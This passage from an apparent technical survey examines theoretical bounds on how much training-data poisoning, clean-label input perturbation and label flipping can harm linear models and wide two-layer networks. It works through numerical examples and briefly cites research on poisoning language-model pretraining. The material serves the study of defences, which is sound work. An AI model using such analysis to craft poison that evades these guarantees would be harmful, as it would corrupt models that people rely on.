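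2Lk/(μn).

For the logistic loss on inputs of length at most 1, with a penalty of 0.1‖w‖², L = 1 and μ = 0.2. Replacing 600 of 60,000 examples then moves the minimiser by at most 0.1. If the clean model gives a test input of length 1 a score above 0.1 or below −0.1, no such attack can change its predicted class. If the attacker instead moves 600 images by 0.1 each, the corruptions sum to at most 135, and the minimiser moves by at most 135/(0.2 × 60,000) ≈ 0.011.

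A stronger penalty makes this bound smaller, but it also shrinks the weights. With a penalty of 0.1‖w‖², the minimiser has length at most 2.6, because the penalty alone on longer weights would exceed 0.693, the loss at w = 0. With 0.001‖w‖², the limit on its length is 26, but the bound on its movement is 10. A user who raises the penalty for safety needs to check that enough scores still exceed the possible movement and that the model remains accurate.

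The formula describes the exact minimiser, which SGD reaches only approximately. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) analyses how stable SGD is when one training example changes. It compares two runs that process the data in the same order but differ in one example. When both runs use the same example, a step on a smooth convex loss doesn't increase the distance between their parameters if the step size is at most 2 divided by the smoothness constant. When they use the differing example, the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

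Replacing k examples therefore moves the final weights by at most 2ηLk for each pass over the data. Hardt and colleagues prove that averaging the weights over the run halves the bound on the loss. For μ-strongly convex losses, each ordinary step also brings the weights of the two runs closer. With one replaced example, the expected distance between them then stays below 2L/(μn) however long training lasts. This matches the formula for the exact minimiser, except that L must now also bound the gradient of the penalty.

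Without strong convexity, the stability bound stops being informative at a much smaller number of poisoned examples than Theorem 2.2 does. The stability bound limits how far poison can move the weights, and therefore how much it can change individual predictions. With η = 1/√n, n = 60,000 and L = 1, that limit is 0.08 for 10 replaced examples and 4.9 for 600. Theorem 2.2 limits the poison's effect on excess risk to 4DLk/n, which is 0.2 for those 600 examples when D = 5. Both bounds can be accurate at once, because weights can move a long way in directions that hardly affect the average loss.

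The side-by-side argument also covers an attacker who sees every example in advance. It compares a poisoned run with the clean run on the same data in the same order. Step t adds at most η‖ζ_t‖ to the distance between them, so the distance never exceeds η · Σ‖ζ‖. The clean run doesn't depend on the attacker, so the theorem for clean data applies to it. If D = G = Z = 1, T = 10,000, Σ‖ζ‖ = 100 and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, then η is 0.005 and the poison adds at most 0.5 to the risk. Theorem 2.2 gives 0.02 against an attacker without foresight. An attacker with foresight may not be able to do as much harm as the 0.5 bound allows, so the difference may come from the method of proof. This argument needs a smooth loss, so unlike Theorem 2.2 it doesn't cover the hinge loss.

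### Defences that make training less stable

Stability can also measure how much an honest example matters when some of the data are already poisoned. Boudou and colleagues give an explicit bound for their server, which keeps the N − f most similar gradients when f of N workers hold poisoned data. If each worker has m examples, then after T steps of size η on a smooth convex loss, changing one honest example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most

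2ηL²T · [f/(N − f) + 1/((N − f)m)].

The first term in the brackets arises because changing one example can alter which workers the server discards. The second is the usual stability bound for (N − f)m examples, and it is the only one that shrinks with more examples per worker. For μ-strongly convex losses, the bound no longer grows with T, but it still contains a term f/(N − 2f) that more data doesn't remove.

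Their lower-bound construction shows how this happens. Three workers have gradients 0, −1 and 0.99, and one of the last two is poisoned. The server averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, so each step moves the weight down by 0.495η. Suppose the first worker holds 100 examples and the gradient of one example changes from 0 to −1. That worker's gradient becomes −0.01, the closest pair is now −0.01 and −1, and each step moves the weight up by 0.505η. With plain averaging, the same change would alter each step by only 0.0033η.

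In a simulation of this worst case with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues found that their formula closely matched the measured gap between training and test loss, including the constants. The construction is artificial, but the mechanism matters for anyone who filters suspicious data. Filtering limits the poison's direct effect, but when two groups of examples look almost equally suspicious, a single honest record can determine which group stays. Boudou and colleagues know of no robust rule that avoids this problem, but they have not proved that none exists.

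### When the cost is smaller than linear

In many ordinary problems a small amount of poison costs far less than the linear bound allows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, consider training data in which a share ε comes from a fixed poison distribution and the rest is clean. They assume that the losses are analytic, meaning that they equal their power series near the clean optimum w₀. They also assume that this optimum is nondegenerate: the gradient there is zero, and the loss curves upwards in every direction. If H is the matrix of second derivatives at w₀ and g is the poison's average gradient there, the new optimum is

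w₀ − εH⁻¹g, plus terms of order ε².

When training and evaluation use the same loss, the clean risk rises by (ε²/2) g · H⁻¹g, plus terms of order ε³. The weights move in proportion to ε, but the gradient of the clean risk is zero at its minimum, so the risk increases with the square of the movement. Halving the poisoning fraction therefore cuts the increase to about a quarter.

Strong convexity gives a similar result without assuming that ε is small. In the example with μ = 0.2, the minimiser moves by at most 0.1. The smoothness constant of the penalised loss is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, so the clean training objective rises by at most (0.45/2) × 0.1² ≈ 0.002.

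To see why the ε² law doesn't contradict the linear lower bound, consider the risk (h/2)w² on [−1, 1], whose curvature is h, and let the attacker add c to every gradient. If h is at least c, training settles at −c/h, where the excess risk is c²/(2h). If h is smaller than c, the weight runs into the edge at −1, where the excess risk is h/2. With c = 0.01 the costs are:

| Curvature h | Excess risk |
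|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 |

For any one bowl-shaped loss, the damage is quadratic in c once c is small enough. But the worst such loss for a given c has curvature h = c, and the damage is then c/2, which is linear in c. Halder and colleagues hold the problem and the poison distribution fixed while ε shrinks, whereas Theorem 2.3 allows a different problem for each amount of corruption. The two straight-line losses that explain the theorem have no curvature, and their minima lie at the edge of the interval, where the gradient isn't zero.

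Relying on the ε² law therefore requires knowing the smallest curvature. If the curvature is 0.001 in some direction and the poison's average gradient has length 1 in that direction, the formula predicts that the weights move by 1,000ε. At ε = 0.01 that is a distance of 10, which is probably too far for an approximation around w₀ to remain valid. Logistic regression without a penalty can fail the condition entirely, because if some linear classifier separates the classes, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss and no finite optimum exists.

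### Heavy tails and other exponents

The ε² law can also fail when the data are heavy-tailed. Halder and colleagues solve a regression model with P coordinates, in which each of the n examples involves one coordinate chosen at random. The size of a clean example depends on a random number U that exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q means more very large examples. The learner caps each example's contribution at τ and fits the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Their main result is for the limit where this penalty goes to zero. A poisoned example has an input of ordinary size and a label shifted in proportion to τ, so this is not a clean-label attack.

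A higher cap keeps more of the rare, informative clean examples but also lets each poisoned example do more harm. Halder and colleagues choose the cap that minimises the excess risk for each ε. The result depends on the amount of data per coordinate.

If P/n stays fixed while ε shrinks, each coordinate receives only a few clean examples. A share of coordinates proportional to ε also receives a poisoned example, which the few clean ones cannot outweigh. The weight on such a coordinate has an error of order τ, so the poison adds a total of order ετ² to the excess risk. Capping adds τ^(−q). The best cap is of order ε^(−1/(q+2)), which gives an excess risk of order ε^(q/(q+2)).

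If n/P goes to infinity first, every coordinate has plenty of clean and poisoned data, and the poison shifts each weight by about ετ. Capping at τ shifts it by about τ^(−(q−1)). The excess risk is the square of the combined shift. The best cap is of order ε^(−1/q), which gives an excess risk of order ε^(2−2/q).

| Tail index q | Exponent with P/n fixed | Exponent with ample data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
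| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| very large | close to 1 | close to 2 |

For q = 2, cutting the poisoning fraction from 1% to 0.01% reduces the damage by a factor of 100 with ample data, but only by a factor of 10 when P/n is fixed. Simulations by Halder and colleagues matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. At q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as they increased P/n.

An exponent below 1 means that the damage exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough. This is consistent with Theorem 2.2, because the theorem's poison term is proportional to ε only if the corruption of each example stays bounded. In the ridge model, the label shift grows with τ, which grows without limit as ε falls. No fixed Z or D exists, since the slope of the squared loss is unbounded and nothing confines the weights to a ball.

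Halder and colleagues built this theory to explain language-model training runs in which the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε. The exact results hold for the regression model, but its connection to language models rests on assumptions they leave to future work.

### A linear model on MNIST

Wang and colleagues tested how the damage depends on sample size. They trained one linear model on clean MNIST as a reference, then trained others on poisoned sets of 500 to 60,000 images, with corruption C set to 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500. Excess loss and excess error rate were both smaller for larger samples and for less corruption, as Theorem 2.2 predicts.

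The paper also reports that the curves seem to change behaviour near C = 250, or about √n for n = 60,000. It describes this as the largest corruption for which the theorem's bound still decreases with sample size. But for any fixed C, the poison's term is proportional to C/n, which decreases as n grows. The value √n is instead roughly where the poison's term becomes as large as the sampling term.

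This comparison may still explain why the curves split where they do. C = 50 falls below √n once n exceeds 2,500, and C = 200 does so once n exceeds 40,000. C = 300 would need more than 90,000 images, more than MNIST's training set contains. Only the three smaller budgets therefore reach the regime where sampling noise dominates.

The theorem's bound is a smooth sum of two terms, so it doesn't predict a sharp transition. With G = Z = 1 and C taken as the total gradient corruption, the two terms are equal at C = 2.5√n. For the full training set, that is about 610, which is above every budget tested. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the two effects than for a threshold at exactly √n. It also tests only particular attacks, and a stronger attack with the same budget could do more harm.

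## Two-layer networks trained on perturbed inputs

The bounds for linear models depend on convexity, and the loss of a two-layer ReLU network is not convex in its inner weights. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by studying networks so wide that they train almost like linear models. Their theorems again bound the error when the poison stays within a budget, but the budget now shrinks as the network gets wider.

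### Why a very wide network is almost linear

As long as no hidden unit switches between active (w_s · x > 0) and inactive, the output is a linear function of the inner weights W. Its coefficients are the entries of ∇f(x; W₀), the gradient of the output with respect to W at its initial value W₀. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model that uses these entries as fixed features of x.

Width matters because it keeps units from switching. The total Euclidean distance the weights must move to change the output by a given amount hardly depends on the width, so each unit in a wide network moves very little. Suppose the total is 5 and all m units move equally far. Each then moves 5/√m. For an input of length 1, the initial value of w_s · x is a standard normal number, and a unit can switch only if the absolute value of this number is smaller than the distance the unit moves.

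| Width m | Movement per unit | Largest share of units that can switch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.4% |

The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the features of two inputs:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; W₀) · ∇f(x′; W₀).

The kernel k(x, x′) determines how training on one example affects the prediction on another. For this network it equals x · x′ times the share of hidden units that are active on both inputs. In a very wide network that share is (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the inputs. If the loss has a slope of size s at the current output, a gradient step of size η on (x′, y′) moves the output at x towards y′ by η s k(x, x′). With η = 1 and s = 1/2, a step on a unit-length input moves the output by 0.25 at that input, by 0.083 at a unit-length input 60 degrees away, and not at all at an input at a right angle.

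Telgarsky (2022) points out in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* that a linear model over fixed features cannot adapt its features to the data, even though this ability is the usual reason given for using neural networks. A guarantee that relies on the kernel therefore covers only networks whose features barely change in training.

### The margin assumption

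Wang and colleagues assume that all clean inputs have length 1 and that the kernel's features separate the two classes. Let z be a random vector with independent standard normal coordinates, which is how the hidden units' weights start out. The assumption is that there are a number γ > 0 and a function v̄, whose values are vectors of length at most 1, such that almost every clean example satisfies

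y · E_z[ (v̄(z) · x) 1(z · x ≥ 0) ] ≥ γ.

Here 1(z · x ≥ 0) is 1 if a unit with weights z is active on x and 0 otherwise. The function v̄ assigns every possible hidden unit a direction to move in. In a network of finite width, changing each w_s by a_s v̄(w_s)/√m moves the weights a total distance of at most 1 and raises the score of every example by about γ. Raising all scores by 5 therefore takes a total movement of at most about 5/γ.

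The margin γ cannot exceed 1/2, because on average only half the units are active on any input. If a linear classifier with a weight vector u of length 1 separates the data with margin at least γ₀, the assumption holds with γ = γ₀/2, taking v̄(z) = u for every z. The assumption also holds for some data that no linear classifier can separate. Telgarsky's example is a parity task in which the label depends only on whether the first two of d coordinates have the same sign. For this task, a closely related margin is of order 1/d.

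The margin γ is at most half the distance between the features of any two inputs with different labels, so it must be small if such inputs are similar. For example, two unit-length images that are 0.1 apart have features about 0.19 apart in a very wide network, so γ is at most 0.096 if they belong to different classes. If the same input can appear with either label, γ cannot be positive, so the assumption of a positive margin rules out label noise in the clean data.

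### Two theorems for clean-label attacks

The attacker perturbs inputs. W_i denotes the inner weights when single-pass SGD reaches example i. Both theorems hold with probability at least 1 − p over the initial weights and the training sample, and in both, ≲ means inequality up to constant factors.

In regime A, the attacker may perturb single examples by a comparatively large amount, but the total budget S must be small. With step size η = 1/((1 + B)²√n),

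average error rate of the W_i ≲ [ln²(√n/4) + ln(24n/p)] / (√n γ²),

provided that B is at most of order γ/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and that the width satisfies

[ln(n/p) + ln² n]/γ⁸ ≲ m ≲ n[ln⁴ n + ln²(n/p)]/(γ⁴S²).

Ignoring logarithms, a width can satisfy both conditions only if S is at most of order γ²√n. This bound grows with n at the same rate as the amount of corruption that is harmless in the linear theorem.

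In regime B, the attacker may perturb every example, but each only slightly. With step size η = 1/(1 + B)²,

average error rate of the W_i ≤ [ln²(√n/4) + ln(24n/p)] / (nγ²),

provided that m is at least of order [ln(n/p) + ln² n]/γ⁸ and that

B ≲ min{ 1/(√(md) + √(m ln(m/p))), γ/(γ + √d + √ln(mn/p)) }.

In all the cases below, the first of the two limits on B is the smaller, at roughly 1/√(md). The total budget nB can then grow in proportion to n, and the error bound falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Wang and colleagues also consider a regime C, for randomly flipped labels.

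### How the proof works

Since a ReLU network's gradients can jump, the proof compares losses on clean and poisoned inputs, in three steps.

**From errors to clean loss.** Let q = 1/(1 + e^z) be the size of the logistic loss's slope at score z. On every misclassified example q is at least 1/2, so the error rate is at most twice the mean of q. Also, q never exceeds the loss, and it is always below 1, so its mean is easy to estimate from a sample. SGD reaches the weights W_i before it uses example i, so the clean version of that example is a fresh test of those weights. Averaging the n tests shows that, with high probability, the average error rate is at most eight times the average clean loss plus a small sampling term.

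The argument has to return to clean examples because the poisoned ones are no longer an independent sample from one distribution. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) gives this as the reason ordinary generalisation bounds do not apply to poisoned data. But the fresh test also requires W_i to be independent of example i, so, like the linear theorem, it does not cover an attacker who sees the whole dataset before poisoning it.

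SGD lowers the loss on the poisoned inputs, so the proof must bound how far the clean loss can exceed the poisoned loss. At initialisation, each w_s has length about √d. Moving x by δ changes each unit's contribution to the score by at most about √d‖δ‖/√m, and the score itself by at most about √(md)‖δ‖, where m is the number of units. The logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz in the score, so the same bound applies to the change in loss.

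For regime A, Wang and colleagues add up these changes and find that the average clean loss exceeds the average poisoned loss by at most about √(md) · S/n.

For regime B, they use convexity to get a bound in proportion to the loss. If R is the clean loss on an example and R̃ the poisoned loss, then R̃ ≥ R − q√(md)B. Since q is at most R,

R̃ ≥ (1 − √(md)B) R.

If √(md)B is at most 1/2, the clean loss is at most twice the poisoned loss. This bound holds for each example separately, so it does not depend on how many examples the attacker perturbs.

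**Bounding the poisoned loss.** The last step adapts a proof that Ji and Telgarsky published in 2019 for clean data. It compares SGD's weights with a reference point W*, which lies a distance λ of about ln(n)/γ from W₀ in the direction given by v̄. The limit on B ensures that perturbed inputs keep most of their margin, so W* gives every poisoned example a high score and a very small loss. As in the linear proof, one then tracks the squared distance from the current weights to W*. It starts at λ², and each step with a substantial loss reduces it, which gives

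average poisoned loss ≲ λ²/(ηn) ≈ ln² n/(γ²ηn).

This is regime B's rate when η is close to 1 and regime A's when η is close to 1/√n. The two error bounds differ by a factor of √n only because the step sizes differ by that factor.

A rough calculation, ignoring logarithms, shows where the minimum width comes from. Each step moves an active unit by at most about ηq/√m, and the values of ηq add up to at most about λ², or 1/γ². No unit therefore moves further than about 1/(γ²√m), and the share of units that can switch is of the same size. A unit that switches changes the output by at most its movement divided by √m, so all of them together change it by about

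m × 1/(γ²√m) × 1/(γ²m) = 1/(γ⁴√m).

This stays below 1 only if m exceeds 1/γ⁸.

The result bounds the average error of the networks W₁ to W_n, not the error of the last network. To use the guarantee, a practitioner can save networks throughout training and deploy one chosen at random, whose expected error equals the average. With a trusted clean test set, they can instead pick the one with the lowest test error, which is no worse than the average, up to measurement error.

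### The numbers for a dataset the size of MNIST

For n = 60,000, d = 784, γ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, setting all hidden constants to 1 gives only order-of-magnitude estimates.

- The required width is 10⁸ × (15.6 + 121.1), or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ hidden units. Each unit has 784 weights, so the network has about 10¹³ parameters.
- Regime B allows B = 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ and bounds the average error by 35.7/600, or about 6%.
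- Regime A bounds the average error by 35.7/2.45, or about 14.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless. It falls below 1 only at about 70 million examples.

The perturbation that regime B allows is smaller than any possible change to an image file. For example, if an image has 256 grey levels and its pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, form a vector of length 10, then after scaling to length 1, raising one pixel by one grey level changes the vector by 0.0004. This is about 1,500 times what the theorem permits.

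A larger margin helps a great deal, because the width depends on its eighth power:

| Margin γ | Required width | B in regime B | Error bound, regime B | γ²√n, the order of S in regime A | Error bound, regime A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6% | 2.4 | useless |
| 0.2 | 5.3 × 10⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5% | 9.8 | useless |
| 0.5 (the maximum) | 35,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% | 61 | 58% |

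In regime B, the allowed perturbation is smaller than a change of one grey level in one pixel, even at the largest possible margin. The bound in regime A is informative only above γ = 0.38.

The labels "small" and "large" describe how the total budget grows with n, and can be misleading at realistic sample sizes. With γ = 0.1 and n = 60,000, regime B's total budget is 60,000 × 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.015, far less than regime A's budget of γ²√n = 2.4. Regime B's budget exceeds regime A's only above about six billion examples.

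Regime A limits B to about γ/√d, which is 0.0036 for γ = 0.1 and 0.018 for γ = 0.5. Neither theorem therefore covers, at any margin, the earlier example of 600 images moved by 0.1 each, although the linear theorem covers it comfortably.

Wang and colleagues note that a faster error rate is possible with a smaller budget. Combining regime B's larger step size with regime A's additive comparison should give an error bound of about 6% plus a multiple of √m · S/n. With γ = 0.1 and the required width, √m is about 117,000, so S must stay near 0.03 to keep the second term at 6%. Step size alone therefore does not explain the poor result in regime A.

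### Why there is a largest width

Here width is limited from above as well as below, whereas theorems about clean data usually set only a minimum width. With γ = 0.1 and S = 1, regime A covers widths from 1.4 × 10¹⁰ to about 9 × 10¹². With S = 10 the upper end falls to about 9 × 10¹⁰, and at S = 26 the range closes. This limit on S is about ten times γ²√n because of the logarithmic factors. Regime B also limits width from above, since an attacker's budget B is fixed in practice and the condition on B then requires the width m to be below about 1/(dB²).

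Both limits come from the step that compares clean and poisoned loss. In the worst case, the sensitivity of a network with m units to a perturbation grows like √m, so the perturbation must be smaller for wider networks if the comparison is to remain useful.

If the factor is √(md), solving for m in regime A gives an upper limit d times smaller than the theorem states, or 784 times smaller for MNIST. A sharper estimate supports the theorem as stated. The output changes by at most ‖δ‖ times the largest singular value of the inner weight matrix, which is about √m + √d at initialisation. When m is much larger than d, this is close to √m, so the factor of d disappears. The same estimate would raise regime B's limit for γ = 0.1 about 30-fold, to nearly 10⁻⁵.

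Even √m is a worst-case figure. The outer weights are randomly +1 or −1, so at initialisation the responses of different units mostly cancel. At a typical input, the gradient of the output with respect to the input has length about √(d/2) at any width. For MNIST this is about 20, whereas √m is 117,000 for m = 1.4 × 10¹⁰. Training could weaken the cancellation, and a proof would have to bound this effect. But the upper limit on width may well come from the method of proof, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their limits are necessary.

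### Accuracy at different widths

Wang and colleagues also trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To make the poisoned inputs, they first trained a model on clean data. They then took a gradient step on the inputs to increase a loss, and shortened the changes to fit the budget for S (regime A) or B (regime B).

The attack increases −ℓ(−z) instead of the ordinary logistic loss ℓ(z). The logistic loss rises fastest on examples the model already gets wrong, so an attacker who maximises it uses much of the budget to make a few wrong predictions worse. The loss −ℓ(−z) also rises as a prediction gets worse, but it levels off once the prediction is clearly wrong. Its slope has size 0.953 at score 3, compared with 0.047 for the logistic loss, and the two values are reversed at score −3. The attack therefore concentrates on examples that the model still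 classifies correctly.

Test accuracy rose steadily with width when the training data was clean. Under poisoning regimes A, B and C, it rose at first, levelled off and then fell at the largest widths on both datasets. The steady rise on clean data suggests that the fall isn't simply a failure to train very wide networks.

The theorems do not explain the fall in accuracy. For n = 60,000 and constants of 1, a width of 100,000 meets the minimum requirement only if the margin γ is at least 0.44, close to its maximum of 0.5. At smaller margins, every width in the experiment is below the minimum. The theorems also cover two-layer networks and two classes, while the experiments used convolutional networks and ten classes. And a guarantee that stops holding at some width doesn't imply that accuracy must drop there. Wang and colleagues say that proving SGD fails on extremely wide networks is an open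 problem. The claim on their conference slides that extremely over-parameterised networks "are more susceptible to attacks" therefore rests on these experiments, which tried one way of perturbing inputs.

Other work shows that great width need not be harmful in every setting, but it doesn't settle the question for perturbed training inputs:

- *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (2021) proves a guarantee for SGD when an adversary corrupts some of the labels. It holds for every width and every initialisation, and the number of examples needed doesn't depend on m. An upper limit on width is thus not a general feature of robustness guarantees, but this attacker changes only labels.
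- *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) reports experiments in which the width of two-layer ReLU networks did not affect the size of the smallest perturbation that changes their predictions. These perturbations were applied to inputs of a trained network, and the training data were clean.

Wang and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and a 2020 conjecture by Bubeck and colleagues that over-parameterisation may be necessary for robustness.

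### Beyond the near-linear regime

A proof that allows the features to change could require far fewer hidden units. For clean data, Telgarsky reduces the width that SGD needs from order 1/γ⁸ to order 1/γ², up to logarithms. His proof lets the weights move a distance of order √m, while the kernel approach requires the distance to stay bounded as m grows. In the parity task with d = 20, where γ is of order 1/d, this reduces the width from order 20⁸ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ to order 400.

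If a similar width sufficed for poisoned data, regime B would allow a much larger B. With γ = 0.1 and the same logarithmic factors, the width would be about 14,000 and the permitted perturbation about 3 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the present value. Telgarsky's theorem doesn't establish that such a width suffices for poisoned data, because it assumes clean examples.

Other researchers keep the kernel and use it to compute certificates for particular datasets, as in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

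In *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and Ban (2024) study how the set of all possible training solutions moves when someone perturbs the training inputs, without relying on great width or the kernel. They follow the whole set because many weight vectors usually fit the same data, whereas a strongly convex loss has a single minimiser to follow. Let F(x) be the set of weight vectors at which the gradient of the training loss on inputs x is zero. This set has the Lipschitz-like property near a trained solution w̄ if there is a constant κ such that, for any two sets of inputs x and x′ close to the original data, every solution in F(x′) near w̄ lies within κ‖x − x′‖ of some solution in F(x).

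They prove this for each layer of a fully connected ReLU network with squared loss. The network must have enough weights to fit the training data exactly, and a matrix of second derivatives must have full rank. When a single example is perturbed in a two-layer network with fixed outer weights, their formula for κ reduces to the length of the output's gradient with respect to the input divided by the length of its gradient with respect to the inner weights. If the output changes a lot with the input but little with the inner weights, those weights must move far to fit the perturbed example again.

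Their smallest example has two weights and the prediction w₁w₂x. The training data are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so every pair with w₁w₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Suppose training ended at (1, 2), and the attacker then shrinks the inputs to 0.8 and 1.6. The old weights now have a loss of 0.4, and an exact fit requires w₁w₂ = 2.5. A linear estimate of the smallest necessary change moves the weights by 0.18, to (1.16, 2.08), and lowers the loss to 0.012. The nearest exact solution is 0.215 from (1, 2), so the estimate is somewhat too small, even for a 20% perturbation.

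The example also shows that the property does not bound the harm. Some new solutions lie close to the old weights, but every new solution predicts 2.5 for a clean test input of 1, where the correct value is 2. The theorem also doesn't determine which solution training finds. The solution set contains both (1, 2.5) and (0.01, 250), so retraining from a different starting point could end far from the original weights.

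Wang, Wang and Ban tested their estimate on ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. After they perturbed one image, the network's loss on it rose from nearly zero to 0.0041, and shifting the weights by the estimated amount lowered the loss to 0.000019. With ten perturbed images, the shift lowered the loss on them from 0.0045 to 0.000062. The estimate finds weights that fit slightly poisoned data without retraining. They did not compare these weights with those of a retrained network or measure the effect on clean test images.

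## Label flips in linear and two-layer models

Under the logistic loss, a label flip changes a linear model's gradient by exactly the length of the input, so k flips on inputs of length at most R change the gradients by at most kR in total. If the weights have length at most D, Theorem 2.2 of Wang and colleagues then adds at most

2DRk/n

to the bound on excess risk. The product DR is the largest score the model can give. If an attacker flips 1% of the labels, the extra term is 0.02 for DR = 1 and 0.2 for DR = 10. With n = 60,000 the theorem's sampling term is 5DR/√n, which is also about 0.02 and 0.2, so 600 flips cost roughly as much as the finite sample does.

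A misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so the error rate is at most the expected loss divided by 0.693. With DR = 1 the loss never falls below 0.313, so this method can't show that the error rate is below 45%. Larger weights allow a lower loss but let each flip add more to the bound. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, some linear classifier separates the clean data with margin 0.5, and there is enough data to make the sampling term negligible. For 1% flips the best limit on the weights is then D ≈ 6.4. The loss is at most 0.041 + 0.127 = 0.168, so the error rate is at most 24%.

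### Random flips in a very wide network

Regime C of Wang and colleagues concerns the wide two-layer ReLU networks of their clean-label theorems, under the same margin assumption, but now each label flips independently with probability β. Single-pass SGD uses the step size η = 1/√n. With probability at least 1 − p,

average error rate of the W_i ≲ [ln²(√n/4) + ln(16n/p)] / (√n γ²),

provided that the network has at least the minimum width of regimes A and B and that, up to logarithmic factors, β is at most of order 1/(γ√n).

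For n = 60,000, 1/√n is 0.0041, or about 245 flipped labels. This figure leaves out the margin and logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the limit scales. The error bound is practically the same as in regime A, so it too is informative only for large margins.

The proof first averages over the flip. The average label of an example is (1 − 2β)y, which has the same sign as y whenever β is below 1/2, so a network that agrees with the average labels also agrees with the true ones. Using the convexity of the loss, Wang and colleagues then show that the clean error rate is at most eight times the average loss on randomly flipped labels, plus a small sampling term. By the flip identity, the expected loss on an example with score z is

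ℓ(z) + βz.

The argument for clean data bounds the first part by about 1/(γ²√n). The weights move a distance of order 1/γ, which lets the scores grow enough for the second part to reach about β/γ. This is no larger than the bound on the first part if β is at most about 1/(γ√n). A smaller margin therefore permits more flips only because the theorem's guarantee is weaker.

Wang and colleagues also remark that the theorem requires β to be at most of order 1/m, which would put an upper limit on the width. But the condition they state doesn't contain m. With γ = 0.1, the minimum width is 1.4 × 10¹⁰, so a flip rate of 1/m would mean an average of 0.000004 flipped labels in 60,000. The term βz doesn't obviously require such a limit either, because the initial scores are of order 1 at any width.

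### Why the limit is pessimistic

If a classifier has error rate e on clean labels, its error rate on randomly flipped labels is

β + (1 − 2β)e.

If each label is flipped at random with the same probability β < 1/2, a classifier's expected error rate on the flipped labels increases with its error rate e on the clean ones, so the best classifier on the flipped labels is also the best on the clean ones. A flip rate of 25% halves the difference between any two classifiers' error rates, so a learner needs more data to tell them apart.

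The limit in regime C comes from the term βz, which penalises confident predictions even when they are right. For β = 0.1, the minimum of ℓ(z) + βz is 0.325, at z = 2.2. The proof multiplies this by eight, so its bound is 2.6 even for a network that scores every example at 2.2 and makes no mistakes. A bound above 1 is uninformative, and the proof's bound exceeds 1 for any β above about 0.027, however much data there is.

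Random flips can still cause errors when a learner minimises the logistic loss over a restricted class. Suppose every true label is +1, and the input is (1, 0) in 90% of cases, (0.1, 0.5) in 5% and (0.1, −0.1) in 5%. The linear classifier with weights (1, 0) is always right. With 10% random flips, the weights that minimise the expected logistic loss are about (2.23, 2.56). They give the third input a score of −0.03, so the classifier gets 5% of cases wrong. This happens because the common input keeps the first weight from growing much beyond 2.2, while the two rare inputs pull the second weight in opposite directions and the longer one has more effect. A constant rate of random flips can therefore cause a constant error under this loss, even with unlimited data, but nothing suggests that the tolerable rate must shrink like 1/√n.

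### Flips that depend on the input

*Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* covers a stronger attacker, who chooses a flip probability for every possible input. This attacker can corrupt one region and leave the rest alone, but can't adapt the flips to the particular sample drawn. Researchers call this adversarial label noise. OPT denotes the lowest error rate that any linear classifier achieves on the corrupted distribution. The paper's bound applies to test labels from that same distribution, so a network's error on true labels can exceed the bound by up to the average flip probability.

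The network has one hidden layer with the leaky ReLU activation max(αz, z), where α lies between 0 and 1. The theorem makes two assumptions about the inputs:

- They have light tails: in every direction, the chance that an input's component exceeds t in size is at most e^(−t/C). The mean of ‖x‖² must also be finite.
- Few of them lie near the boundary of the best linear classifier. If v is its weight vector, scaled to length 1, then φ(γ) is the probability that |v · x| is at most γ.

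Single-pass SGD on the logistic loss then reaches a network whose expected error rate is at most

(4/α) · [OPT · (1 + (C/γ)(1 + ln(1/OPT))) + φ(γ)],

for whichever γ makes this smallest. If the inputs have bounded density in every direction, φ(γ) is proportional to γ, and setting γ = √OPT gives a bound of order √OPT, up to a logarithm.

When OPT = 1%, the constants push the bound above 100%, even though √OPT is only 10%. With standard Gaussian inputs, C is about 1.25 and φ(γ) is at most 0.8γ. The best choice of γ is about 0.3, which gives a bound of 1.93/α. Even for α = 1, the bound falls below 100% only when OPT is under about 0.2%.

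A gap around the boundary helps much more. If the inputs have length at most 1 and all lie at least γ₀ from the boundary, the proof gives a bound of (4/α)(1 + 1/γ₀) · OPT. For OPT = 1% and γ₀ = 0.5, this is 12% when α = 1 and 24% when α = 0.5. With α = 1 the network is a linear model, and the bound is half the 24% that Theorem 2.2 gives for the same margin and share of flips.

The proof compares how fast two quantities grow. As long as the error is high, the correlation between the network's weights and a copy of v placed in every hidden unit grows in proportion to the number of steps t. The length of the weight vector grows no faster than √t. A correlation with a vector of length 1 can't exceed the length of the weights, so the error must become low before the first quantity overtakes the second. The argument doesn't depend on the network's width, but it does need the leak, which ensures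 that every unit receives at least a share α of the gradient. For an ordinary ReLU, α is 0, so the bound is infinite.

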